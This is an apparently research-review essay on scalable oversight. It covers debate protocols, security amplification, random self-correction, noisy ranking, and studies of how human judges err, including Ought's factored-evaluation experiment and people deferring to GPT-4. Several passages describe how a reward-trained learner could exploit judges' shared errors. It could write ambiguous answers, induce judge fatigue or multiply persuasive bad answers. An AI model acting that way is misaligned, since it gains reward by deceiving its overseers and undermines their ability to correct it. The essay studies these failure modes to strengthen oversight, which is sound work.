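The UK AI Security Institute's work on debate treats random and systematic human errors separately. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) models the human as a function from questions to probability distributions over answers. He supposes that some large procedure would give a safe result if it could query this human without limit. The procedure has to repeat a question enough times to overcome random errors. If the human is reliably wrong about a question, repeating it only confirms the wrong answer, so the procedure has to reach its result through different questions.

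*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the same institute, assumes that random errors average out during training, so its concern is systematic errors. It predicts that good human input will be among the hardest things to get, because this requires finding questions that the human answers correctly and whose answers still settle the original question.

### Security amplification

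Security amplification tries to build groups that are harder to attack than their members. An *attack* is a message that makes an agent stop cooperating. If a clever argument for sabotage persuades one person, it will also persuade ten copies of that person, so a vote among them is useless. Christiano hoped that a group might be able to deal with a message containing the argument by answering small, ordinary questions, without any member reading the whole argument.

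This requires a measure of how unusual a question is. Let μ(Q) be the probability that someone picking questions at random, by any method that isn't malicious, would pick Q. Christiano defines the complexity of Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a million picks has a complexity of about 20 bits. Half the time, the random process picks a question, starts answering it and outputs one of the subquestions that arise. A subquestion that arises in many tasks is therefore common. If each question has N subquestions, then

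μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum runs over all the questions Qᵢ that lead to the subquestion Q′. Suppose 1,000 equally probable network plans all raise the question of whether a certain firewall setting blocks outside traffic, and N is 16. The subquestion is then at least 31 times as probable as any one of the plans, which makes it about 5 bits simpler. If only 20 plans raise it, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is simpler at all.

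Repeated splitting ends at questions too simple to split. If the simplest attack is more complex than any of these questions, no member of the group ever sees an attack. Christiano thought people could partly test this by searching for simple attacks, and that they could feasibly check 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that many questions would contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. A search of 100 million random questions has a 63% chance of including a particular question that is drawn one time in 100 million, but only a 0.1% chance of including one that is a thousand times rarer.

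The method assumes that answering small questions is enough to solve hard problems. A translator may be able to translate a sentence without being able to explain how, and a group whose members each see only a fragment will translate it worse. If the work is split finely enough, the group may have to rely on a dictionary. Christiano accepted such losses, provided that enough copies of this limited overseer could still solve hard problems in other ways. He didn't know whether they could, and he expected his definition of complexity to need replacing.

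The scheme works less well against ordinary mistakes than against attacks, because an overseer can easily be wrong about a short, common question, such as one about the firewall setting, and splitting produces questions of this kind. These errors are at least easier to find and fix, because a team of specialists can check a common question very carefully once and everyone can reuse the answer.

### Correcting a program with random questions

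For some mathematical questions, an exact method can avoid an overseer's fixed errors. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed it for computer programs, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises it.

Suppose a program is meant to compute f(x) = 7x modulo 101, that is, the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. It always gives the same wrong answer for x = 20. To get around this, choose r at random from 0 to 100 and use

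f(20) = f(20 + r) − f(r),

again modulo 101. If r is 50, the program has to compute f(70), which is 86, and f(50), which is 47. The difference is 39, the correct value of f(20), and the program never had to answer the question it gets wrong.

Every value of r is equally likely, and so is every value of 20 + r. If the program is wrong on 5% of inputs, each of the two calls therefore has a 5% chance of landing on one of them. The difference can be wrong only if at least one call is wrong, which happens at most 10% of the time. With three trials, each using a fresh r, the majority answer is wrong at most

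3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the time. Five trials bring this below 0.9%. These limits hold for every x, including those on which the program always fails. The random choice of r has turned a fixed error into a random one, which voting can remove.

Similar formulas exist for polynomials. For a quadratic function,

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r),

so each trial takes three calls and is wrong at most 15% of the time. A polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 calls. At degree nine the limit reaches 50%, and voting no longer guarantees anything.

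The method also can't remove errors when the wrong answers satisfy the same formula as the correct ones. A program that computes 8x instead of 7x is wrong on every input except 0, and f(x + r) − f(r) gives 8x for every r. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore pair the corrector with a tester, which checks the program before anyone relies on the corrections.

The technique needs a formula that links the answer at x to answers at random inputs, although Warmbrand introduces it as if it worked for any function. Few of the questions people are asked have such a formula. No one knows how to work out whether a contract clause is fair by combining the answers to two randomly chosen questions, neither of which reveals anything about the clause. Rewording the question is a weak substitute because it removes only the errors that the wording caused. A lawyer who misunderstands the law will misjudge the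 clause in any wording. Splitting the question into parts doesn't disguise it either, since most parts of a question about tax law are still about tax law.

### Ranking without asking again

Comparisons allow a partial correction without any disguise, because each item appears in many comparisons. In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) study a judge who compares every pair of n items once. Each comparison is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, the errors are independent across pairs, and no pair can be compared again.

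Suppose the judge gets 40% of the pairs wrong, and two items have 100 others between them in the true order. The higher item should win about 60 of its 100 comparisons with those others, and the lower one about 40. The chance that the lower item wins more of them is well under 1%, compared with a 40% chance of error when the two are compared directly. If two items are adjacent in the true order, every other item ranks above both or below both, so only their direct comparison helps, and the exact order can't be recovered.

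Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. With high probability, the average item in that order is off by a number of places that does not grow with n, the number of items, and the worst-placed item is off by at most a constant multiple of log n. Finding the best order is intractable for arbitrary comparisons, but with random errors of this kind it takes polynomial time and roughly n log n comparisons. Recovering the exact order from a judge who gave a fresh verdict each time would take about as many comparisons.

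A developer ranking a learner's answers may not mind much if neighbouring answers are swapped. But this result covers fixed errors only when they are scattered. If the judge prefers long answers, a long answer can win nearly all its comparisons, and the ranking that best fits the comparisons will place it too high.

### Letting an opponent overrule the human

Irving's own proposal assumes only that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody has to know which questions those are. One AI debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. The protocol adds two rules to their debate.

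1. Bob chooses a classifier that marks some questions as rejected. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the human, Bob can replace the answer with any other.
2. The classifier may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If Alice defends a false claim, Bob can reject the questions that the human gets wrong and substitute the right answers, so Alice has to win as if the human made no errors. If the claim is true, Bob can replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that survives any such interference. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors. Because Bob's interference adds to the human's own mistakes, up to a 2ε-fraction of the answers may be wrong. The protocol therefore gains safety but rejects some true claims.

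A classifier that covers every possible question is too large for Bob to write down. Irving borrows a device from *cross-examination*, in which one debater questions a saved copy of the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that cross-examination in theory extends debate from PSPACE (the problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory) to the larger class NEXP (which allows exponentially long solutions).

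In Irving's version, the program saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, just after the debate's main question arrives. The program queries Cliff to find out whether Bob rejects some question y, then resets Cliff to the saved state, so Cliff can't adapt to what happens later in the debate. Alice and Bob, who both continue from that point, know what Cliff will do. The program also samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. About 1,500 samples are enough to distinguish a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate with 95% confidence, and they require no human time.

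Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter, and this may be very hard. Irving considered building the classifier gradually as the debate narrows, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so Bob can't simply divide the allowance among the branches. Irving also wasn't sure how much of the result would still hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

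### The halting-oracle objection

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, replied with an analogy that replaces the human with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a given computer program would eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a program T stops, and μ gives all programs equal weight. The questions relevant to T may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. In that case, Bob can reject all of them, and Alice can't win unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

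The same problem could arise with human judges. If μ gives equal weight to a million questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule 10,000 answers. A literature review that depends on 100 answers would fail because Bob can overrule all of them, however reliable the human was. Alice needs an argument that draws on more than 10,000 questions, or so many separate arguments that Bob can't block them all.

Wei Dai noted that the objection assumes Bob picks the classifier after seeing the main question, and asked whether that was right. It is in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply didn't address the halting oracle. Using a separate μ for each topic might answer the objection, because Bob's allowance would then cover only 1% of the questions about, say, caffeine and learning. But the human would then have to be right on 99% of the questions within every topic, which is a much stronger assumption than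 99% overall.

### Which questions count towards ε

Irving himself raised the problem of choosing μ. μ could be the distribution of questions that people normally receive, or the distribution that trained debaters produce. These can differ enormously, because debaters may steer towards strange questions. A human who is wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most questions in a debate if the debaters concentrate on that 1%.

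The damage depends on how heavily debates concentrate on particular questions. If no question is more than c times as likely in a debate as under the natural distribution μ, and the human's error rate under μ is ε, then the error rate in debates is at most cε. When ε is 1%, this bound is 8% for c = 8, but 100%, which is useless, for c = 100. The base-2 logarithm of the smallest such c is Christiano's complexity measure applied to a whole distribution of questions, so a debate within 3 bits of μ multiplies the error rate by at most 8. Neither debate rule enforces such a limit, since the second restricts only how often Bob may reject questions.

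Using the debaters' own distribution avoids this mismatch, and a developer can always sample it by running the debaters. But that distribution changes as they train, so an error rate measured earlier may no longer hold. Irving acknowledges that with either choice, the limit on human error remains an assumption.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answers. Irving replied that a developer who knows μ can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on larger teams with more expertise and time, and compare ordinary answers with those. Otherwise, he suggested increasing ε until the debates stop making progress on the task, then reducing it a little, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

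Comparing ordinary judges with a better team reveals only the errors that extra effort removes. If ordinary judges are wrong on 3% of questions and the experts make the same mistake on two thirds of those, the comparison suggests an error rate of only 1%. Tuning ε by progress finds how much protection the task can tolerate, which may be less than the human's errors require.

### Prover-estimator debate

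Irving's post mentioned forthcoming work on debaters with limited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol designed to address *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a false claim but neither can tell which claim it is. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, and splits this into claims that it has no factors in various ranges. Bob can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but finding a factor, which would show which of Alice's claims is false, may take far too long.

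The new protocol lets Bob express this uncertainty.

1. Alice, the *prover*, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities that they are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward if she predicts the direction of Bob's error, as shown by the estimates in the next round.
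4. In the last round, the human's answer takes the place of those estimates.

If neither debater can find the flaw, Bob spreads a little doubt over all the subclaims, and Alice can't profit from any of them.

To be sure of winning with a true claim, Alice needs a *ρ-stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρδ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict has a ρ of 4. This condition resembles the K-Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate, but it also covers correlated errors. (A July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the definition of ρ-stability that had affected the main theorem.) Stability isn't needed for safety, because Bob can still defeat a false claim if Alice's argument is unstable.

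Stability limits the effect of small doubts about many answers but doesn't protect against a definite error in one. A conclusion that rests on a single study has a ρ of 1, because it is exactly as uncertain as that study. If the human always misjudges the study, the conclusion is always wrong.

The proofs also treat the human as a fixed function whose answers are true by definition. The available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so the human's round, which comes last, counts most. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of splitting, it counts 1,024 times as much as the first. Where the human is reliably wrong, Alice can collect that large reward if Bob estimates the truth, and the debate settles on the human's mistake if Bob learns to predict the human instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they hope future protocols will reduce. *How to Have a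 Sensitive Debate* (2026), which works in the same framework, still represents the human as a fixed function of the question.

### Procedures that tolerate wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) comes closer to Irving's idea, though it uses one AI system instead of two. The paper calls a computation *ε-robust* if changing at most a fraction ε of the answers it receives never changes its result. If the human answers at most that fraction of the questions wrongly, the result is the same as with a perfect human, whether or not the errors would recur. The fraction is taken over the questions asked during the computation, so μ need not be chosen.

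Robustness also makes the computation cheap to check.

1. The AI system runs the whole computation and commits cryptographically to every question and answer, so that it can't change them later.
2. It proves that these answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks a few of the questions at random and puts them to the human.

If more than 1% of the recorded answers differ from the human's, 300 checks miss all of them less than 5% of the time. If fewer differ, a 1%-robust computation still gives the same result. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many questions the computation involves. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can work with a fixed number of checks for every computation, since a result that depends on every answer requires checking every answer.

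The hard part is finding a robust computation for the task. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose a verdict needs correct answers to all of 100 questions, and five people answer each one. The verdict stays correct despite any two wrong answers among the 500, but a single misconception shared by all five people makes it wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make the related criticism that debate and similar protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

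### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Most theoretical work on debate examines whether honest debaters can win and leaves open how they would learn to. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not initially know how the judge decides. In each round, they receive a new question, propose an answer, debate, and see the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer.

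Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic debaters can be forced to make with a faultless judge. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to kd. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. A randomised strategy for cooperating debaters makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

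In one of their examples, the correct answer is the same for every question, either always yes or always no. Four debates are possible on each question, and three of them lead the judge to the right verdict. If the judge always follows this pattern, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. If the judge instead gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters argue, the verdicts are right only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time and carry no information. The debaters are then wrong in half the rounds, which is one and a half times the rate of the judge's added failures.

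## Human judges in factored evaluation

Some of these protocols treat the human as a fixed function, and others as a source of random answers. Factored evaluation depends on real people, who may fit neither description. To see which is closer, it helps to know how often people repeat a mistake when they judge the same question again, and how often a second person makes the same mistake.

### Who judges, and on what day

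Two people may disagree about whether a quotation supports a claim because one of them made a careless mistake and would answer differently tomorrow, or because they hold different views that neither would change. Two people can also agree because they are making the same mistake, which can't be detected from their answers.

In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) write that a criminal court judge's mood and fatigue, and even the weather, have modest but detectable effects on decisions. In their book *Noise*, they call this *occasion noise* and distinguish it from lasting differences between judges, some of whom are consistently harsher while others react differently to particular features of a case.

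Social Science Space's *Daniel Kahneman on Noise* (2021) gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who calls the same print a match one day and inconclusive on another. Kahneman counts this as noise if the analyst had only the print, but as bias if the analyst had meanwhile heard about the ballistics evidence. In the second case the input has changed, so even a deterministic analyst could give different answers.

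Let pⱼ(x) be the probability that judge j gets question x wrong. If a program draws a judge at random from a pool for each question, the overseer's probability of error is the average over the pool:

e(x) = E[pⱼ(x)], averaged over judges j.

Even if every judge is perfectly consistent, so that pⱼ(x) is always 0 or 1, drawing a judge at random makes the overseer non-deterministic, as random selection did with Eckhardt and Lee's pool of programs.

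The chance that two judgements of the same question are both wrong is E[pⱼ(x)²] if the same judge makes both, and E[e(x)²] if two different judges do. This assumes that the draws are independent once the question and the judges are fixed. The total variance of the errors then splits into three parts:

ε − ε² = (ε − E[pⱼ(x)²]) + (E[pⱼ(x)²] − E[e(x)²]) + (E[e(x)²] − ε²).

The first bracket measures momentary slips, the second measures lasting differences between judges, and the third measures how much the whole pool's errors concentrate on the same questions.

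In a hypothetical pool of judges, every judge is always wrong on the same 4% of questions. Each judge also has private blind spots covering 5% of the remaining questions, and errs 2% of the time outside them. The average error rate is 10.6%.

| Two judgements of one question | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| By the same judge | 8.8% |
| By two different judges | 4.5% |
| If every error were independent | 1.1% |

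Asking one judge any number of times and taking the majority leaves an error rate of 8.8%, because it removes only the slips. Asking many different judges also removes each judge's private blind spots and leaves only the 4% that everyone gets wrong.

### Ought's film reviews

The research organisation Ought tested factored evaluation with people in 2020. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and colleagues, describes the procedure.

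1. An expert, who worked for Ought, read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to consider the claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The expert built a *claim tree* in support of the claim, whether or not it was true. The tree contained subclaims and short quotes from the review that supported them.
3. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the steps.
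4. Each judge saw one step of the tree without the others and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown.

Ought prepared each tree at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, some judges checked whether the quotes supported the subclaims, while others checked whether the subclaims, if true, would support the main claim.

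The final verdict followed a *weakest-link* rule: the program accepted the main claim only if every step passed. To test a step, it took a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates and compared it with a threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%.

The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgements. Of the trees, 24 had true main claims and 25 had false ones. At least four different people judged each step. At depth 2, a tree had 4.2 steps on average, and each step received about 7.5 judgements. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepted.

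| Depth | Percentile used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is. Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. The perfect precision at depth 0 is based on only two accepted claims. Judges with no evidence did no better than chance, guessing right on 20 of 51 claims. The gap between depths 1 and 2 is too small to show that the extra splitting helped, as Ought acknowledges. The counts behind the first two rows also add up to 51 trees instead of 49.

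Other settings gave much worse results. At depth 2, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% had a precision of 60% and an accuracy of 59%. The median with a threshold of 75% had the same precision and an accuracy of 55%. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%.

Ought had expected pooling to smooth out occasional errors. Instead, judges' estimates for the same step varied widely. The judges also tended to believe what they read, so their errors were not purely random. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. Averaging more judges' estimates would not have removed this bias.

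The best setting at depth 2 uses the 1st percentile of seven or eight estimates, which is close to the lowest, so one very doubtful judge can get a claim rejected. Suppose only 20% of judges notice the flaw in a bad step. A majority vote among seven rejects the step 3.3% of the time, while a rule that lets any one of them veto it rejects it 79% of the time. Ought's 1st-percentile rule rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. With about 32 judgements per tree, a mistaken veto in just 2.7% of judgements is enough to reject that share of true claims.

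### Why false claims got through

Ought reviewed the errors made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% to find their causes. It examined nine false claims that had passed, although the published precision for this setting is more consistent with eight.

A step passes this test only if roughly three quarters of its judges lean towards accepting it. If seven judges each had an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw, five or more of them would miss it only 0.5% of the time. Nine of the 25 false claims passed, far more than that error rate would produce. On the flawed steps in these trees, a typical judge was probably more likely to miss the problem than to see it, so a larger panel would have confirmed the mistake.

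Ought's explanations fit this. In eight of the nine trees, judges overlooked the absence of a key piece of evidence. Eight trees had steps that were too complex, and seven had both problems. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotes, so they could not point out that this evidence was missing.

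In another tree, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Ought estimates that in such cases the claim is more than 60% likely given the quote alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who reasoned perfectly from the quote would therefore get the answer wrong. The split caused this error by removing the context, so it recurs across judges however consistent they are.

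Not all nine cases show that people share mistakes. Ought decided on reflection that three of the main claims weren't necessarily false, so the judges may have been right about them. The 12 true claims that failed the same test are also weak evidence about the judges, since in eight cases a mistake by the expert who built the tree contributed substantially to the failure. Those mistakes are also the same for every judge, because every judge sees the same badly built tree.

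Ought suggested simpler steps and written explanations in the rebuttals, but hadn't tested either. Both would change what the judges see, which is more promising for these errors than adding judges.

As reported, the design never had the same person judge the same step twice. The variation between judges could therefore come from stable differences in how they read evidence or from mistakes that each would have corrected on a second attempt. Some of it may also come from the experiment itself, because Ought adjusted the instructions along the way and many participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought excluded judgements from people who reported that judging other steps had influenced them.

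### Asking the same person again

Researchers who collect labels for language data have run the missing test on other tasks. They usually use *test–retest*, in which they give people some of the same items again later and count how often they repeat their answers.

The simplest version of this test, asking a judge the same question twice, is unreliable because the judge may remember their first answer. Suppose a judge remembers and repeats that answer half the time, and would agree with it 74% of the time if they judged afresh. The test then shows 87% agreement. The extra work of a retest can also lower agreement. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that tired annotators can become careless or distracted and lower their standards during a retest.

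When people are asked the same question twice, a longer interval weakens their memory of the first answer but gives them time to learn something or change their minds. The right interval depends on the use. If a worker gets the same subquestion twice in an afternoon, memory makes their answers close to deterministic, even if their opinion is unstable over a month.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 publications in the main archive of computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those whose interval could be determined had annotators label the items again in the same session. Two studies that compared intervals found that people became less consistent as the interval grew.

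Abercrombie and colleagues then had 16 people label 50 short texts for each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. The tasks were to spot offensive language, classify sentiment, decide whether one sentence followed from another, and decide whether an expression referred to something.

| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats the label after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
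| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Reference | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed about a quarter of their labels. Individuals kept between 67.5% and 81.5% of theirs. An earlier study of hate speech by some of the same researchers found that people kept 74.5% of their labels over a similar interval.

Comparing the two columns shows how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Two judges disagree as often as one judge disagrees with themselves, plus an amount that depends on how much the two judges' usual tendencies differ. Different people disagreed on 33.3% of labels, and the same people changed 25.8% of their labels the second time, so individual inconsistency can account for about 77% of the disagreement between people. This share is lowest for entailment, at 66%.

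These rates probably overstate how unstable people are on ordinary material, because the researchers deliberately picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The rates also don't show how the instability is distributed across texts. For offensive language, which had only two labels, 74.4% agreement could mean that people depart from their usual answer on a random 15% of occasions, whatever the text, or that they choose between the labels at random on half of the texts and always give the same answer on the others. Repeating the question and taking a vote would help only in the first case.

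Other studies suggest that judges are inconsistent mainly on hard or finely balanced questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses to their own queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The 29 slight preferences are too few to rule out random choice, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

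At the other extreme, *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes an expert who labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same word sequences came up again weeks or months later, the expert's new labels matched the earlier ones at least 99% of the time. The expert treats this as an upper limit, because formulaic phrases are the easiest to label consistently. Even so, a trained person who applies clear rules can come very close to a deterministic overseer.

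Agreement between people varies just as much. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 AI responses had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing AI-written research reports agreed on 71.4% of judgements across 5,651 pairs, and they agreed more about law than about the arts. Neither figure measures how often people were right.

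### Changes of mind that lean one way

Even an unstable judge can have a predictable bias. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100, the maximum for harmfulness, but rated the same request in different words 0.

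In the harm-ratings dataset, people gave scores more than 30 points apart to 16.7% of pairs that meant the same thing. The pairs differed in wording, so a person who always gives identical text the same score, but reacts to wording, could produce all of these contradictions. The other dataset contains exact repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues classified only 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. Those cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often.

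The less consistent half of the harm raters also gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Inconsistency wouldn't lower the average if it only scattered ratings evenly around each prompt's proper score. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

However, part of this link may come from how the study measures inconsistency. Someone who rated every prompt 100 would never contradict themselves and would have the highest average. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't know whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

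### Questions with more than one right answer

A changed label isn't always an error, because more than one rating of an item can be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) studies this *rating indeterminacy*. Whether a comment counts as toxic may depend on the culture it comes from, and a form that offers only "yes" and "no" makes a rater who accepts both answers pick one.

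They trace a recorded rating back through three stages. A rater has a *stable response set*, which contains every option that the rater would consistently endorse after careful thought. Lapses of attention can change this set, and the rater then selects one option from what remains. For each item, this gives

O = F(Eθ),

where θ is the distribution of stable response sets across raters, E holds the probabilities of each lapse, F holds the probabilities of choosing each option from a set, and O is the distribution of recorded answers.

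Suppose 50% of raters accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no" and 30% accept both, with no lapses. If those who accept both choose "yes" 80% of the time, 74% of the recorded answers are "yes". If they choose it 20% of the time, 56% are. The raters' views are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of how raters choose when they accept both answers.

Retest figures therefore overstate error. If careful people find two answers equally acceptable on 30% of items and pick between them at random, they contradict themselves on 15% of all items without making a mistake. That would explain more than half of the changed labels in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, but nobody measured the true share of such items. When two researchers with relevant training tried to classify the study's items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, they often disagreed, and their final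 classifications didn't explain which items people labelled consistently.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. Ought's format already partly serves this purpose, since an undecided judge can answer 50%. But that option doesn't help when judges interpret the claim differently. One judge might count a 23-year-old graduate as a "kid" and another might not, and each could be consistent.

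A learner trained by reward can also exploit the way judges settle doubtful cases. If nearly all judges answer "yes" when a case is ambiguous, the learner gains reward by writing ambiguous answers, even though no individual verdict is clearly wrong.

### Judges who follow the AI system

The most worrying shared errors come from the learner. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. This seemed to show that ordinary people could oversee a more knowledgeable system by questioning it.

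In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among people who hadn't consulted the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

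This strategy beats both the person and the model even if the person can't detect the model's mistakes. The pattern doesn't prove that people used the strategy, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern didn't appear in a second task, which involved questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first stated how confident they were in each option. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually right, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgement. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

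GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants ended up right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so even after their research they did no better than if they had accepted GPT-4's answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and still more confident after their research. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Judges in Ought's experiment had the same difficulty noticing what was missing.

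The participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so they were somewhat sensitive to errors. They lacked expertise in the subjects, and experts considered only 39% of the suggested research questions useful on the items that GPT-4 got wrong. Factored evaluation aims to give people questions they can handle, so this experiment shows what happens when splitting a question doesn't make it easy enough.

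Polling more judges doesn't help if they all defer to the model. Deference also harms training more than a 25% error rate suggests, because a judge who accepts every answer, right or wrong, gives the learner nothing to learn from. The judges' errors change whenever the learner's do, so the judges' past mistakes won't predict their next ones.

### How random human error is

The main evidence for treating people as roughly random comes from the retests. People change many of their answers to difficult items over two weeks, and the same instability could cause most disagreement between people. The instability is also hard to screen out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency.

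Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's proposal about systematic human errors, argued that a theory of human error needs to be much more complex than a single error rate. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or under stress, and how hard a question is depends on who is answering. He expects some of these causes to produce nearly random errors, while manipulation produces errors in a direction the manipulator chooses.

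A single cause of error, such as fatigue, can fit either model. Suppose a judge errs 2% of the time when fresh and 20% when tired, and is tired a tenth of the time, for an average error rate of 3.8%. Two judgements made at unrelated times are both wrong 0.14% of the time. Two made in the same session are both wrong 0.44% of the time, about three times as often. Spreading the work over several days turns most of this shared error into independent error. A learner that can't tell when the judge is tired can't exploit the fatigue, but one that writes very long answers can cause it.

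Manipulation and deference don't fade with time in the same way. A misleading argument that persuades one person today will probably persuade many others next week, because it relies on something they have in common. Similarly, if most readers fail to notice that a piece of evidence is missing, later readers will probably miss it too.

Neither a uniform error rate nor a deterministic overseer describes people well. Consistency varies too much between questions for a uniform error rate, from little better than chance on close preferences to 99% on Latin grammar. A deterministic overseer fits an expert who follows clear rules, but it fits individual people poorly on hard questions. The evidence best supports a mixture of frequent random errors on difficult steps and some errors that most judges share. How many errors they share is unknown. Ought's nine trees are enough to show that shared errors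 exist in factored evaluation, but they come from one exploratory experiment on claims that its own staff wrote.

The mixture can also change during training while the judges stay the same. Suppose people misjudge ordinary answers at random 10% of the time, and misjudge one persuasive type of bad answer 95% of the time. If one answer in a thousand is of this type, a second judge repeats a first judge's failure 11% of the time, and the overseer looks almost completely random. If training by reward raises the share of this type to half of all answers, the second judge repeats the failure 87% of the time.

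## Learned overseers: repeatable flaws and random scores

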